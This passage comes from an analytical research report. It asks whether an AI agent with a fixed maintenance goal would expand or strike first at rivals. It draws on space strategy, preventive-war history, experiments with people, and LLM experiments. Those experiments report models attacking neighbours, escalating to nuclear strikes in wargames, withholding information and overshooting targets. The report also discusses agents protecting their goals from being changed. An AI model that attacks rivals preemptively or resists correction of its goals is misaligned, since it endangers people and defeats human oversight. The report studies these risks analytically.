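|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

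Nobody can build such a machine yet. Armstrong and Sandberg name the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies as their weakest assumptions. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so they assume 40 probes are sent to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust. If the dust were ten times as dense, reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take more than 700 trillion probes by their formula.

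Even if the energy is trivial, the agent still has to trust the probes. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with a goal that threatens the car, as in the earlier example, successfully sending one to each of 4.13 billion galaxies would create about 4,100 rivals, each with a galaxy to itself. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan limits this problem because the probes fly straight to their targets and need only two or three generations of copies to reach every star, so goals have fewer chances to drift than in a slow spread from star to star. But to expect less than one rival, the agent would still have to get the risk below about one in four billion per probe.

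Lane also objects that a civilization with 100 colonies is 100 times easier to find than one with a single planet, and that finding one colony would probably reveal the rest. He adds that colonies hundreds of light years apart would diverge and might come to fear each other, which would create a new dark forest. He also doubts that colonies would work as a buffer, since a stealthy invader could pass between them.

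The agent doesn't have to decide quickly. The edge of the region it can reach is about 13 billion light years away and closes in by roughly one light year per year, so waiting a million years loses only about one reachable galaxy in 4,500. If aliens are expanding towards it at nearly the same speed, the delay moves the eventual border by about half a million light years, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of light years initially between them. During that million years, the agent might learn from astronomy whether any rival threatens it.

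An agent has more reason to hurry if its rival is nearby. The abstract of Anders Sandberg's report *Space races settling the universe fast* states that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the one with more resources completely shuts out the other. It also recommends first expanding nearby at low speed to gather resources for faster and longer journeys. Fear of a rival from its own planet might therefore give an agent reason to expand this century, but distant aliens don't.

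### Fortifying one place

Whether the agent can safely stay at home depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Branwen (2009) argues in *Colder wars* that attack does, because defenders in space can't build fortifications or fall back, can't easily see an asteroid coming, and may never learn who sent it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge held a similar view in *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), writing that "anything stationary and visible is dead", by which he mainly meant planets.

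Millidge's 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for war between two galaxies. He assumes that each side controls a whole galaxy, that both are equally capable and cautious, and that nothing travels faster than light. The attacker would then have to spend far more than the defender. He considers three kinds of weapon:

- **Lasers.** 80,000 Hours estimates that a galaxy's combined lasers could deliver, every second, about a thousand times the energy needed to blow the Earth apart. They can't change course, however, so they work only against targets whose position the attacker can predict.
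- **Fast projectiles.** These can steer towards a moving target, but the defender only has to push them aside. A push that changes a projectile's sideways speed by one metre per second a year before impact makes it miss by 31,500 kilometres, unless it can steer back.
- **Invasion fleets.** These have to brake, and in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge expects the braking to be visible for thousands of years. It also takes a great deal of fuel. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, stopping 30 grams takes a probe of 13.6 tonnes.

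Millidge, who warns that he isn't a physicist, disagrees with Branwen less than it seems, since both think a fixed, visible target is vulnerable. Millidge's later defender survives by spreading out and moving unpredictably. An ordinary planet can't do this, so an agent that wants to protect its home planet, like the one Bostrom describes, has a serious problem. A single small object that can move is among the easiest things to protect. The owner of the red car, for example, can put the car in a small habitat with enough fuel for billions of years and let it drift between the stars.

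This defence has a gap, because a fleet is easy to see but a 30-gram seed may not be. Armstrong and Sandberg think people would be lucky to notice one braking. If a seed landed in an empty star system near the car, it could build an industry there, and the attacker would no longer have to fight from millions of light years away. An agent that wants to fortify one place therefore has reason to watch a much larger area.

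Watching takes far fewer probes than occupying. Lane describes a network of about 50,000 probes that covers the galaxy's disc in some five million years. If each probe has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. If the agent instead occupies every galaxy it can reach, it should expect thousands of failures. Even a 5% risk may be too much if the agent thinks aliens are unlikely to come while it still cares about the car.

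Millidge's conclusion also assumes two sides of similar strength, and an agent with one garage is far weaker than a civilization with 100,000 galaxies. How much this matters depends on what the aliens want. Suppose an attack takes 100 times as many resources as the defence it has to overcome. If the agent spends 2% of its star system's resources on defence, aliens who want the system for its resources would have to spend twice what they could gain, so they should leave it alone however strong they are. But only an agent with about 1,000 galaxies of its own could stop aliens who would spend everything they have to turn the last red car blue. Millidge makes an exception for attackers with ideological motives, and that exception is the best case for Soares and Yudkowsky's claim.

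Some dangers may also be impossible to shield against. Hanson and colleagues mention that a civilization might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at light speed and destroy everything it reached. If that can happen, the agent could protect itself only by preventing others from causing it, which favours policing as much space as possible. The agent's own probes would then be dangerous too, because any that malfunctioned could trigger the collapse.

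### Which goals make the effort worthwhile

A person with other things to live for can reasonably accept a small risk from aliens. If someone gave up half of everything she enjoyed to lower the chance of losing it all from 1% to 0.5%, she would be much worse off. A civilization that gave up its art and leisure to devote itself entirely to surviving and expanding would also destroy much of what it feared invaders would destroy.

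This objection doesn't apply to an agent whose only goal is the car, because it has nothing else to give up. Its reasons for accepting the risk must come from the form of the goal or from the dangers its defences would create.

An agent has no reason to think about other galaxies if its goal ends in a few centuries, or if it discounts the future at almost any rate. At a rate of 0.0001 a year, a red year a million years from now counts for about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of a red year today, even though an agent with that rate looked very patient when its rival was a painter in the next town.

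A threshold gives the agent a limited reason to act against distant threats. Suppose it wants to be 99% sure that the car will stay red for a billion years. In the slower of the two scenarios, aliens have about a 25% chance in that time of reaching an agent that stays at home. If the agent would lose the car in one visit out of ten, the chance of losing it this way is 2.5%, which is too high. Better defences that reduce this to one visit in 25 bring the chance down to 1%, and if nothing else threatens the car, the agent can stop there.

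An agent with a goal of all-or-nothing permanence has no such stopping point. The total danger from distant aliens is finite, so the agent's efforts against them could decide whether it succeeds. Soares and Yudkowsky's claim is therefore most plausible for this agent. But it should send a probe to another galaxy only if the probe is more likely to stop a threat to the car than to become one.

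## What wars and experiments with people show

States have often had to decide whether to strike a rival because of what it might do later, and historians know a good deal about what they chose. States differ somewhat from the agent with the red car, because no state wants only one thing. Laboratory experiments come closer to the example, because researchers can give people something they might lose and no way to gain more by attacking.

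### How often states strike first out of fear

Preemptive wars are very rare. Betts (2003) reports in *Striking First* that the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three in the twentieth century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967. Betts thinks only Israel was clearly right. Its borders made it easy to overrun, and its economy could not have coped for long with so many reservists called up. China feared that American forces would attack it once they reached its border, a fear Betts considers almost certainly mistaken. In 1914 the great powers' war plans relied on moving fast, so when one began to mobilize, the others felt they had to follow.

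Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, groups preemptive and preventive wars together because his data don't show how imminent a threat was. He uses 79 wars between 1816 and 1997, each with over a thousand battle casualties. One database records which side made the first attack in strength. Another records which side wanted to overturn the status quo. Lindley calls these states revisionist and treats all others as status quo powers, which roughly correspond to satisfied agents.

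| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Status quo power | 53 | No |
| Status quo power | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Status quo power | Status quo power | 2 | Probably |

The share of wars that states started out of fear is therefore between 19% and 33%. Lindley's best estimate is 29%, or 23 wars, based on the attackers' relative strength. In the 53 wars in the first row, the attacker had on average 70% of the two sides' combined power. In the 15 wars in the second row, it had 45%. Adding the 11 doubtful wars to those 15 raises the average to 48%, about what we would expect if eight of the 11 were also started out of fear.

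This estimate assumes that frightened attackers tend to be weak, whereas the usual theory of preventive war is about a state that is still strong but expects to decline. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that weaker states rarely start such wars, because they would probably lose, and treats Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. Lindley's weak attackers may have been desperate, but their weakness is poor evidence that they were acting preventively.

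The first row matters more to a satisfied agent. Two thirds of these wars began when a state that wanted change attacked one that didn't, so a satisfied state has reason to fear expansionists. The attackers also tended to choose weaker targets, which is a reason to invest in stronger defenses.

Only two wars in the database were between status quo powers, which seems to support Schweller's doubt that fear alone can cause war. But that count is probably too low. A frightened state that seizes a buffer zone also changes the status quo, so the database may well class it as revisionist.

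Status quo powers that attacked revisionists won 7 of their 15 wars. Attackers in general have done little better. Lindley and Schildkraut find that they won 55% of the large interstate wars between 1815 and 1991, and only 33% of the 23 since 1945. They infer that many leaders miscalculated, which is plausible, though a state can sensibly start a war it will probably lose if it expects to do even worse by waiting. The owner of a fairly safe red car has no such reason to attack. If it would lose the car whenever an attack failed, a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of winning would be far too low.

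### Why the counts disagree

The figures of three preemptive wars in a century and 23 preemptive or preventive wars in two centuries already differ widely, and counting wars by the attackers' own explanations would give a much larger figure. Betts observes that attackers always call their attack preventive or preemptive, while victims always call it aggression.

Using databases avoids relying on speeches, but it produces odd results of its own. Lindley's rules classify the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive because the data label North Vietnam as revisionist and the United States as the attacker. One of his databases lists Poland as starting the Second World War because it records the first military action of any kind, including a threat. The two databases differ on who started 22 of the 79 wars. Lindley does not correct the anomalies, because he thinks that correcting only the ones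 he noticed might bias the result.

Levy would rather study the preventive motive than count preventive wars. He knows of no war that the motive was enough to cause by itself. He thinks it may have been necessary for Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, but even where it was necessary, other causes could be necessary too. The order of events can also mislead. German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop Russia's rise, but they insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so that it would get the blame. World War I, which Reiter counts as preemptive, therefore also had a preventive motive.

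In his earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy uses historical cases to suggest what strengthens the motive. He lists four of a state's expectations: how fast it will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win now at an acceptable cost. The first two affect how well its defence will hold later, and the last two resemble p and q in the test for striking first. Levy also lists the leaders' attitude to risk, the army's influence and trouble at home. These are hypotheses, and counting wars can't test them, because the fact that a war happened doesn't show what its leaders expected.

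Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, measured the preventive motive across many pairs of states, separately from whether they went to war. The motive was often present when states fought, but it had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a declining state faces a rising rival in half of all wars and also in half of all pairs of states at peace. The motive would then be as common in peace as in war, so it wouldn't help predict either.

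Levy objects that a single index of power, based on things like population, steel and soldiers, misses the changes that frighten leaders most. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the trans-Siberian railway would soon let Russia move far more troops to East Asia. Israel was alarmed in 1955 when Egypt bought Czech weapons. Neither the railway nor the weapons purchase would change such an index much. So Lemke's result is good evidence against a general rule that decline leads to war, but weaker evidence about sudden jumps in a rival's strength.

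A list of wars also leaves out every state that was afraid but did not attack. If 23 states attacked out of fear, the strength of that motive depends on whether 30 states felt it or 3,000. Britain, for example, did not fight the United States when the Americans were overtaking it at the end of the nineteenth century. Senior American officials considered attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, but the United States attacked neither.

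*The Preemptive Paradox*, a dissertation on how great powers respond to rising ones, attributes this restraint mostly to a lack of fear. A rising state can't yet do much harm, so established powers worry more about the rivals that can hurt them today. This bears on the painter in the next town. If the explanation is right, states mostly ignore distant, growing rivals, even though the theory of preventive war implies that this is the best time to strike.

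### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A rival's nuclear programme is a good test of the preventive motive. It could suddenly make the rival much stronger, and it depends on a few buildings that a state can bomb without starting a full war. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

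*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) partly solves the problem of missing cases by including attacks that states seriously considered as well as those they made. Its data cover 1941 to 2000. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they accepted substantial harm to their own interests to do so. The estimated effect of violent conflict is positive and nearly three times its standard error. Another team later got the same figure from the same data, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

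This fits the test for striking first in one respect. States responded to their estimate of p, the chance that the rival would attack, and not just to the rival's growing strength. For example, the United States didn't bomb Britain or France when they built nuclear weapons. But under the test, an attacker should also care about retaliation, which is part of s. Perhaps the states in the data thought a nuclear-armed enemy would be so much worse that retaliation could not change their decision. They may also have underestimated the retaliation.

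*Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) finds that limited strikes on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes have generally been ineffective, often because the target was not close to having a weapon. The Allies attacked a plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, but Germany probably would not have come close to a bomb in time anyway. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed.

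Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a nuclear weapon before mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A state that relied on the estimate would have thought it had two years to decide whether to act.

Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the usual example of a successful strike. Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But Betts points out that a reactor alone doesn't make a weapons programme, and it isn't clear that Iraq was close to having the other plants it needed. Within a decade Iraq had learned to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. Betts finds it hard to tell whether the attack slowed the programme or spurred it on. In the test, q is the chance of removing the danger for good, so it may be low even if a strike always destroys the building.

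The same question arose on 13 June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could build a nuclear weapon within months and that this threatened Israel's survival. Iran said its programme was peaceful and the attack was unprovoked. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and at an American base in Qatar near the end, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had been monitoring its uranium.

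Israeli officials called the first attack preemptive. If the danger was a bomb that Iran might build within months, the attack was preventive, though the two countries had already exchanged missile fire in 2024 and Israel could argue that the conflict had begun long before. The suspension of inspections illustrates a drawback that the test leaves out. A strike can make it harder for the attacker to see what its rival does next and to judge whether it needs to strike again.

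### A proposal to sabotage AI projects

Some writers expect states to reason about AI as they have about nuclear programmes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, says that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. States would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, by means ranging from spying and hacking to attacks on power plants and physical strikes.

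MAIM is an imperfect match for nuclear deterrence because it threatens to stop a project before anyone can use it, rather than to punish an attack afterward. It is a threat of preventive action, and if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's results partly support the prediction that states would take such risks, but Reiter's cases suggest they might choose their targets badly. A state that misjudged the date of a nuclear test by two years could also overlook an AI project that was nearly finished, or bomb one that was making no progress.

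Critics doubt that MAIM would be peaceful or stable. *Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom* objects that constant sabotage and physical attacks sound like a hot war, and that the proposal still dismisses an agreed halt to AI development as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own, and that the resulting uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely.

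That seems too strong as a general claim. Suppose a finished project is worth 10 to the state that builds it, a sabotaged one is worth −2, and not building is worth 0. If rivals would sabotage the project with probability x, building is worth 10(1 − x) − 2x on average, so the state does better not to build if x is above about 83%. If its rivals really would sabotage any project they found, not building is a stable result, because nobody gains by changing course.

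But the stability depends on how much a finished superintelligence is worth. If it is worth 1,000 instead of 10, x has to be above 99.8%, which is a better record than any intelligence service has. A larger advantage gives rivals more reason to sabotage a project, but it also gives the builder more reason to gamble on hiding it. If sabotage only delays the project, the gamble is even more attractive because the builder can try again.

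### Paying to disable someone who might attack

Wars mix fear with greed, pride and old quarrels. To isolate fear, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which players had no reason to attack except to protect themselves. An attack takes a little money from the attacker and much more from the other player. If neither attacks, both keep all their money. A significant proportion of participants attacked anyway, and they were no less likely to attack a member of their own group than an outsider. The groups were "minimal", meaning they had no history or rivalry.

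In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same game, Simunovic concludes that people will pay to protect what they have left even when staying passive is clearly the better choice and they have no reasonable cause to expect an attack. Whether this is a mistake depends on how likely the other players are to attack. Suppose attacking costs the attacker $1, being attacked costs $10, and a player who attacks first is safe. Attacking then loses less money on average if the chance that the other player would otherwise attack is above 10%. If more than one player in ten attacks out of fear, the fear is justified, even though nobody would have needed to attack if everyone had stayed calm.

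*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports a further experiment, with 176 participants, that tested for both fear and spite and found that fear led to attacks but spite did not. Spite could also have explained the attacks, since some people might pay a little to hurt a stranger a lot.

The game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) is closer to the hold-or-attack game with the red and green cars. Two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on, and can no longer deactivate the attacker. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but people strongly feared it and protected themselves against it.

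Fear could therefore cause attacks even when no player was malicious, because no one could be sure of that. Mutual trust reduced the hostility considerably.

Groups behave similarly. *What makes people go to war* (Boehm, Rusch and Guererk, 2016) found that the wish to protect their own group led people to attack another group that might be a threat, as well as to retaliate. When the experimenters removed the threat, aggression fell sharply and the groups reached full peace, which is the clearest experimental support for a security motive. The result also suggests that defences can work better than reassurance.

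Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, added a shift in power. In each of two stages, a rising player proposes how to divide something, and a declining player accepts or fights. The rising player is more likely to win a fight in the second stage. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit to a later offer, as Fearon and Powell's theories predict. Communication and repeated play also reduced preventive wars. High costs of fighting almost eliminated them after some kinds of first offer.

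Talking helped, which is some evidence that even nonbinding promises can be useful. But these players were dividing money for an hour or so, and a player who trusted the wrong person lost very little. The owner of a red car that has to last for millennia has much more to lose from one mistake.

### What carries over to artificial agents

The results of the experiments depend partly on emotion. People attacked even when the danger was slight, and Levy cites evidence that leaders take excessive risks to keep what they already have. An artificial agent that only calculates might be calmer, though the arithmetic of the $1 and $10 game would be the same for it as for a person. It would also still have to deal with people, and if it knew they were nervous, it would have a sound reason to expect an attack.

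Domestic politics restrains states in ways that may not apply to an artificial agent. President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", as Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* recounts. A 1950 policy document said the idea would be repugnant to many Americans. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, says moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly. An agent that cares only about a car has no voters, and it has no such aversion unless somebody gives it one.

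Levy finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states from starting preventive wars. But he thinks *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller 1992) went too far in claiming that no democracy had ever started one, and the United States has since invaded Iraq, in 2003. Part of his explanation for the restraint is that leaders can avoid answering for a war by waiting and leaving the danger to a successor. This reason would not apply to an agent whose maintenance goal lasts for centuries, because it has no successor to leave the danger to.

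Mortality may matter even more, because it is one of the best arguments for waiting. The Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1950 feared Stalin, who died three years later. Those who wanted to bomb China's nuclear sites saw Mao as a fanatic, but by the early 1970s he was a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. Betts takes these cases as evidence that waiting an opponent out is wise. He also considers the best counterexample, France's failure to act when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and points out that nobody then foresaw how bad the war would be.

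An artificial rival might not die, retire or lose an election. If it also protects its goal from being changed, as Bostrom expects, the painter will want exactly the same thing in 2060 as he does today, and waiting will mostly give him time to open more workshops. The historical record therefore probably makes waiting look safer than it would be against such a rival. The record is a better guide to rivals whose goals people can still correct.

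Repeated dealings made peace easier in the laboratory. Artificial agents could deal with one another thousands of times a day and build a record of good behaviour much faster than states can. But in Abbink and de Haan's game, a player who deactivates the other never faces retaliation, and neither would an agent strong enough to disable a rival permanently. A long record of honest trades gives little protection against such an attack, because the two will not trade again.

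## How AI models behave when told to keep a goal met

Researchers can now test AI agents with the kinds of games they have long used to study people. The agents are mostly large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, which read a description of a situation and reply with a choice. An experiment would closely match the question in this report if the model had a goal to maintain, had already met it, and faced a rival that could undo it. No published experiment seems to have all three features, but several have one or two.

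### Keeping a number on target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on a simple maintenance goal. The model had to keep a number at a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each of 100 steps it chose how much to add, then saw the new level and its reward, which fell if the number was too high or too low. Both models mostly succeeded over ten runs each.

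When they had to keep two numbers on target, both models often failed. They typically did well at first, then kept adding to one number long after it had passed its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the number was 10,984 above its target. It can't have been building a reserve against random changes, because those in the published excerpts are never larger than 7.

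The steps of five suggest that the model, a program trained to continue text, may simply have continued the series in its own record, even though its choices look like those of an expansionist. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a longer account on LessWrong by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, lists this "self-imitation" among several possible causes. Others are that models have trouble handling two goals at once, or that they fall back on maximizing when confused. Self-imitation fits the run above well, but it is a weaker fit for another run, in which GPT-4o mini kept adding two, three or four in no particular order until the number was more than 200 too high.

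Newer models seem to keep to a goal more steadily. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models ran a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and kept to the goal of maximizing profit even under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. Maximizing profit is an open-ended goal, so this doesn't show whether the newer models would stop at a target.

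*BioBlue* gives some reason to doubt that an instruction is enough to produce a satisfied agent, at least in small models with more than one goal to maintain. It did not test for fear, because no other agent took part.

### Sharing and attacking when food is plentiful

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models on a 30-by-30 grid where they needed energy to stay alive, but did not tell them to survive. Standing still used one unit of energy per step, moving used two, and a food source provided 50. A model could give energy to its neighbours, or kill them and take theirs.

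In one set of runs with food available, up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, mostly when it was sharing less, but no other model attacked. When food was concentrated in two rich patches, GPT-4.1-mini settled down once it had enough energy and the population had reached its limit, as a satisfied agent might, while GPT-4o kept exploring.

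Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. They repeated the test but added one sentence to tell the model that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, when told it is a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

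Attacks seem to become more common when food runs out, but it is hard to say by how much. Masumori and Ikegami call GPT-4o's attacks occasional when food is plentiful but give no percentage, and a rate per trial isn't comparable to a rate over 1,000 steps. A single killing in 1,000 steps would also barely show on a graph.

The high rates are also weak evidence about how satisfied agents behave. A starving agent that kills for energy is competing for food, and it would have the same motive if its neighbour were harmless. An attack by a well-fed agent would be more informative, but it could still have several causes. The agent might fear its neighbours, want energy to reproduce (which took 150 units), or attack because it had read in the prompt that killing others was a way to get their energy. In one published example, an agent with 343 units noted that the agents around it posed no threat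 and stayed where it was.

It is also doubtful that the models had survival as a stable goal. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told them to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of the trials, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed a neighbour for energy in half of its earlier trials, entered the poison every time. Gemini may have ranked its instructions above its own survival, and its own survival above its neighbour's. It could equally have done whatever each prompt emphasised most.

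Agents can also hinder each other without attacking. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in a setting where agents needed information that other agents held, and an agent neither gained nor lost anything by sending it. Some of the models withheld information even though they were instructed to maximize the group's success. This is the closest recent result to an agent hindering others for no benefit. But the other agents posed no danger to the one that withheld, so it wasn't protecting itself, and failing to answer a request is very different from disabling another agent.

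### Simulated crises

Experiments on international crises do include dangerous rivals. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had eight models recommend what a state should do in 151 situations written by experts. They varied the state and the wording and collected about 380,000 answers. When the question was how far to escalate, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

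In 25 of the situations, the model had to decide how strongly to take preventive action against another state's nuclear programme. The models differed much less on these decisions than on escalation, with significant differences between only 5 of the 28 possible pairs of models, compared with 27 on escalation. However, all of these prompts said that the model's own state's survival was in danger, so the results can't show whether the models would have left the programme alone without that threat.

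*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game, in which two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played four versions 20 times. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war, nearly always in the first period. The share rose to 81% with three agents and fell to 42.5% when agents could send each other public messages. Communication had also helped people in laboratory experiments.

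Some of the models gave reasons that sound like the security motive. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". But the prompt ranked attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, above mutual peace, so a model had reason to attack even if it was sure its opponent would not. Chupilkin classified 28% of the reasoning in the basic game as precautionary or preemptive, but that share is a poor guide to why wars began because most of the reasoning came from peaceful games. The 28 peaceful games ran for ten periods and produced 560 pieces of reasoning, while the 52 wars produced 106. So at least 80 or so of the roughly 186 precautionary or preemptive passages came from games in which nobody attacked.

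This game would be much more relevant if the prompt ranked mutual peace first and a successful attack second. It would then describe the hold-or-attack game between the owners of the red and green cars, and any remaining attacks would be much harder to explain by greed.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even when they were losing. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once.

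Payne's results may differ less from Jensen and colleagues' than the headline figures of 95% and 8% to 23% suggest, because a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would contain at least one strike. This comparison is only rough, because real choices in a crisis depend on earlier ones.

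Some of Payne's scenarios involved a rising power and a declining one. In all of these games, of which there were at most six, Payne found reasoning about acting before the balance shifted. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote that it had limited time before its position got worse and that it had to seize the opportunity. This is the preventive motive that Levy and Fearon describe in states. The declining power had something like a maintenance goal, since it wanted to keep its leading position. It wasn't satisfied, though, because it could win the game by taking territory, and its rival was already challenging it.

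### Why deadlines made the models more aggressive

In both Chupilkin's and Payne's experiments, models became more aggressive if they knew when the game would end, even though an end date should weaken a satisfied agent's motive to act against rivals. All 80 of Chupilkin's games with a known end led to war, including all 20 played by Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic version. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in Payne's games without a deadline and in every game with one.

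These results don't contradict the argument about end dates, because the models had something to gain. In Chupilkin's game, a player who attacks in the last period gets the best outcome and faces no retaliation. Several models reasoned backwards from the last period and concluded that they should attack at once. In Payne's games, whoever was ahead at the deadline won, so a model that was behind had to catch up or lose. An agent whose car is already red and only needs to stay red until Friday has no such reason to attack on Thursday.

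The results are still a reason for caution about trying to make an AI safer by giving it a short horizon. An end date helps if the agent only has to keep what it has, but an agent competing for a prize may take a last chance to win it as the date approaches.

### Fear, or a part in a story

A model might attack a rival to protect a goal from a perceived threat, or because it is continuing a story in which leaders usually attack. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about wars and nuclear strategy, and the prompts in these experiments often provide much of the story.

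Payne's prompts are the clearest case of a prompt giving the model a reason to act early. One scenario told both players that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". In the scenarios about rising and declining powers, the prompt warned the declining side that looking weak would speed up its decline. When a model then reasons that it must act before things get worse, it may only be repeating the prompt.

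The same is true of some of the personalities that Payne finds in the models. Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, and Payne compares this to President Nixon's "madman theory". But the prompt had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a style of "intuitive with bravado", and some of Gemini's remarks use nearly those words. Claude also mentioned its unpredictable reputation when it played that leader.

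Payne replies that Cold War cues can't have determined the outcomes, because the three models behaved very differently with the same prompts. That is a fair reply to the claim that the prompts alone determined the outcomes, but it doesn't rule out role-play, since different models could play the same role differently.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change what models choose. Jensen and colleagues found that three of their eight models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. By their account, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Answers varied even when the wording stayed the same. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times with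 the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts.

Masumori and Ikegami instead think their extra sentence made GPT-4o attack less in a "game" because its attacks without it reflected a genuine survival instinct. That is possible, but the sentence may just have suggested a friendlier kind of story. The sample also seems tiny. Every percentage they report for these trials is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and version. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

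A model that is role-playing a frightened general can still do real damage if it controls real computers. But role-play would change how we should expect the model to behave. An agent with a security motive should respond to how dangerous its rival is, whereas an agent playing a part should respond to how the prompt describes the scene. None of these experiments varies the danger to a satisfied agent while keeping the description the same.

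### The missing experiment

The table shows how close each experiment comes to the red car.

| Experiment | Did something have to stay true? | Was the agent satisfied? | Could a rival undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | Yes | Yes, at the start | No |
| Masumori and Ikegami, plentiful food | Only if the model wanted to stay alive | Perhaps | Yes |
| Masumori and Ikegami, no food | Only if the model wanted to stay alive | No | Yes |
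| *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* | No | No | No |
| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear programmes | The state's survival | No, the prompt said it was in danger | Yes |
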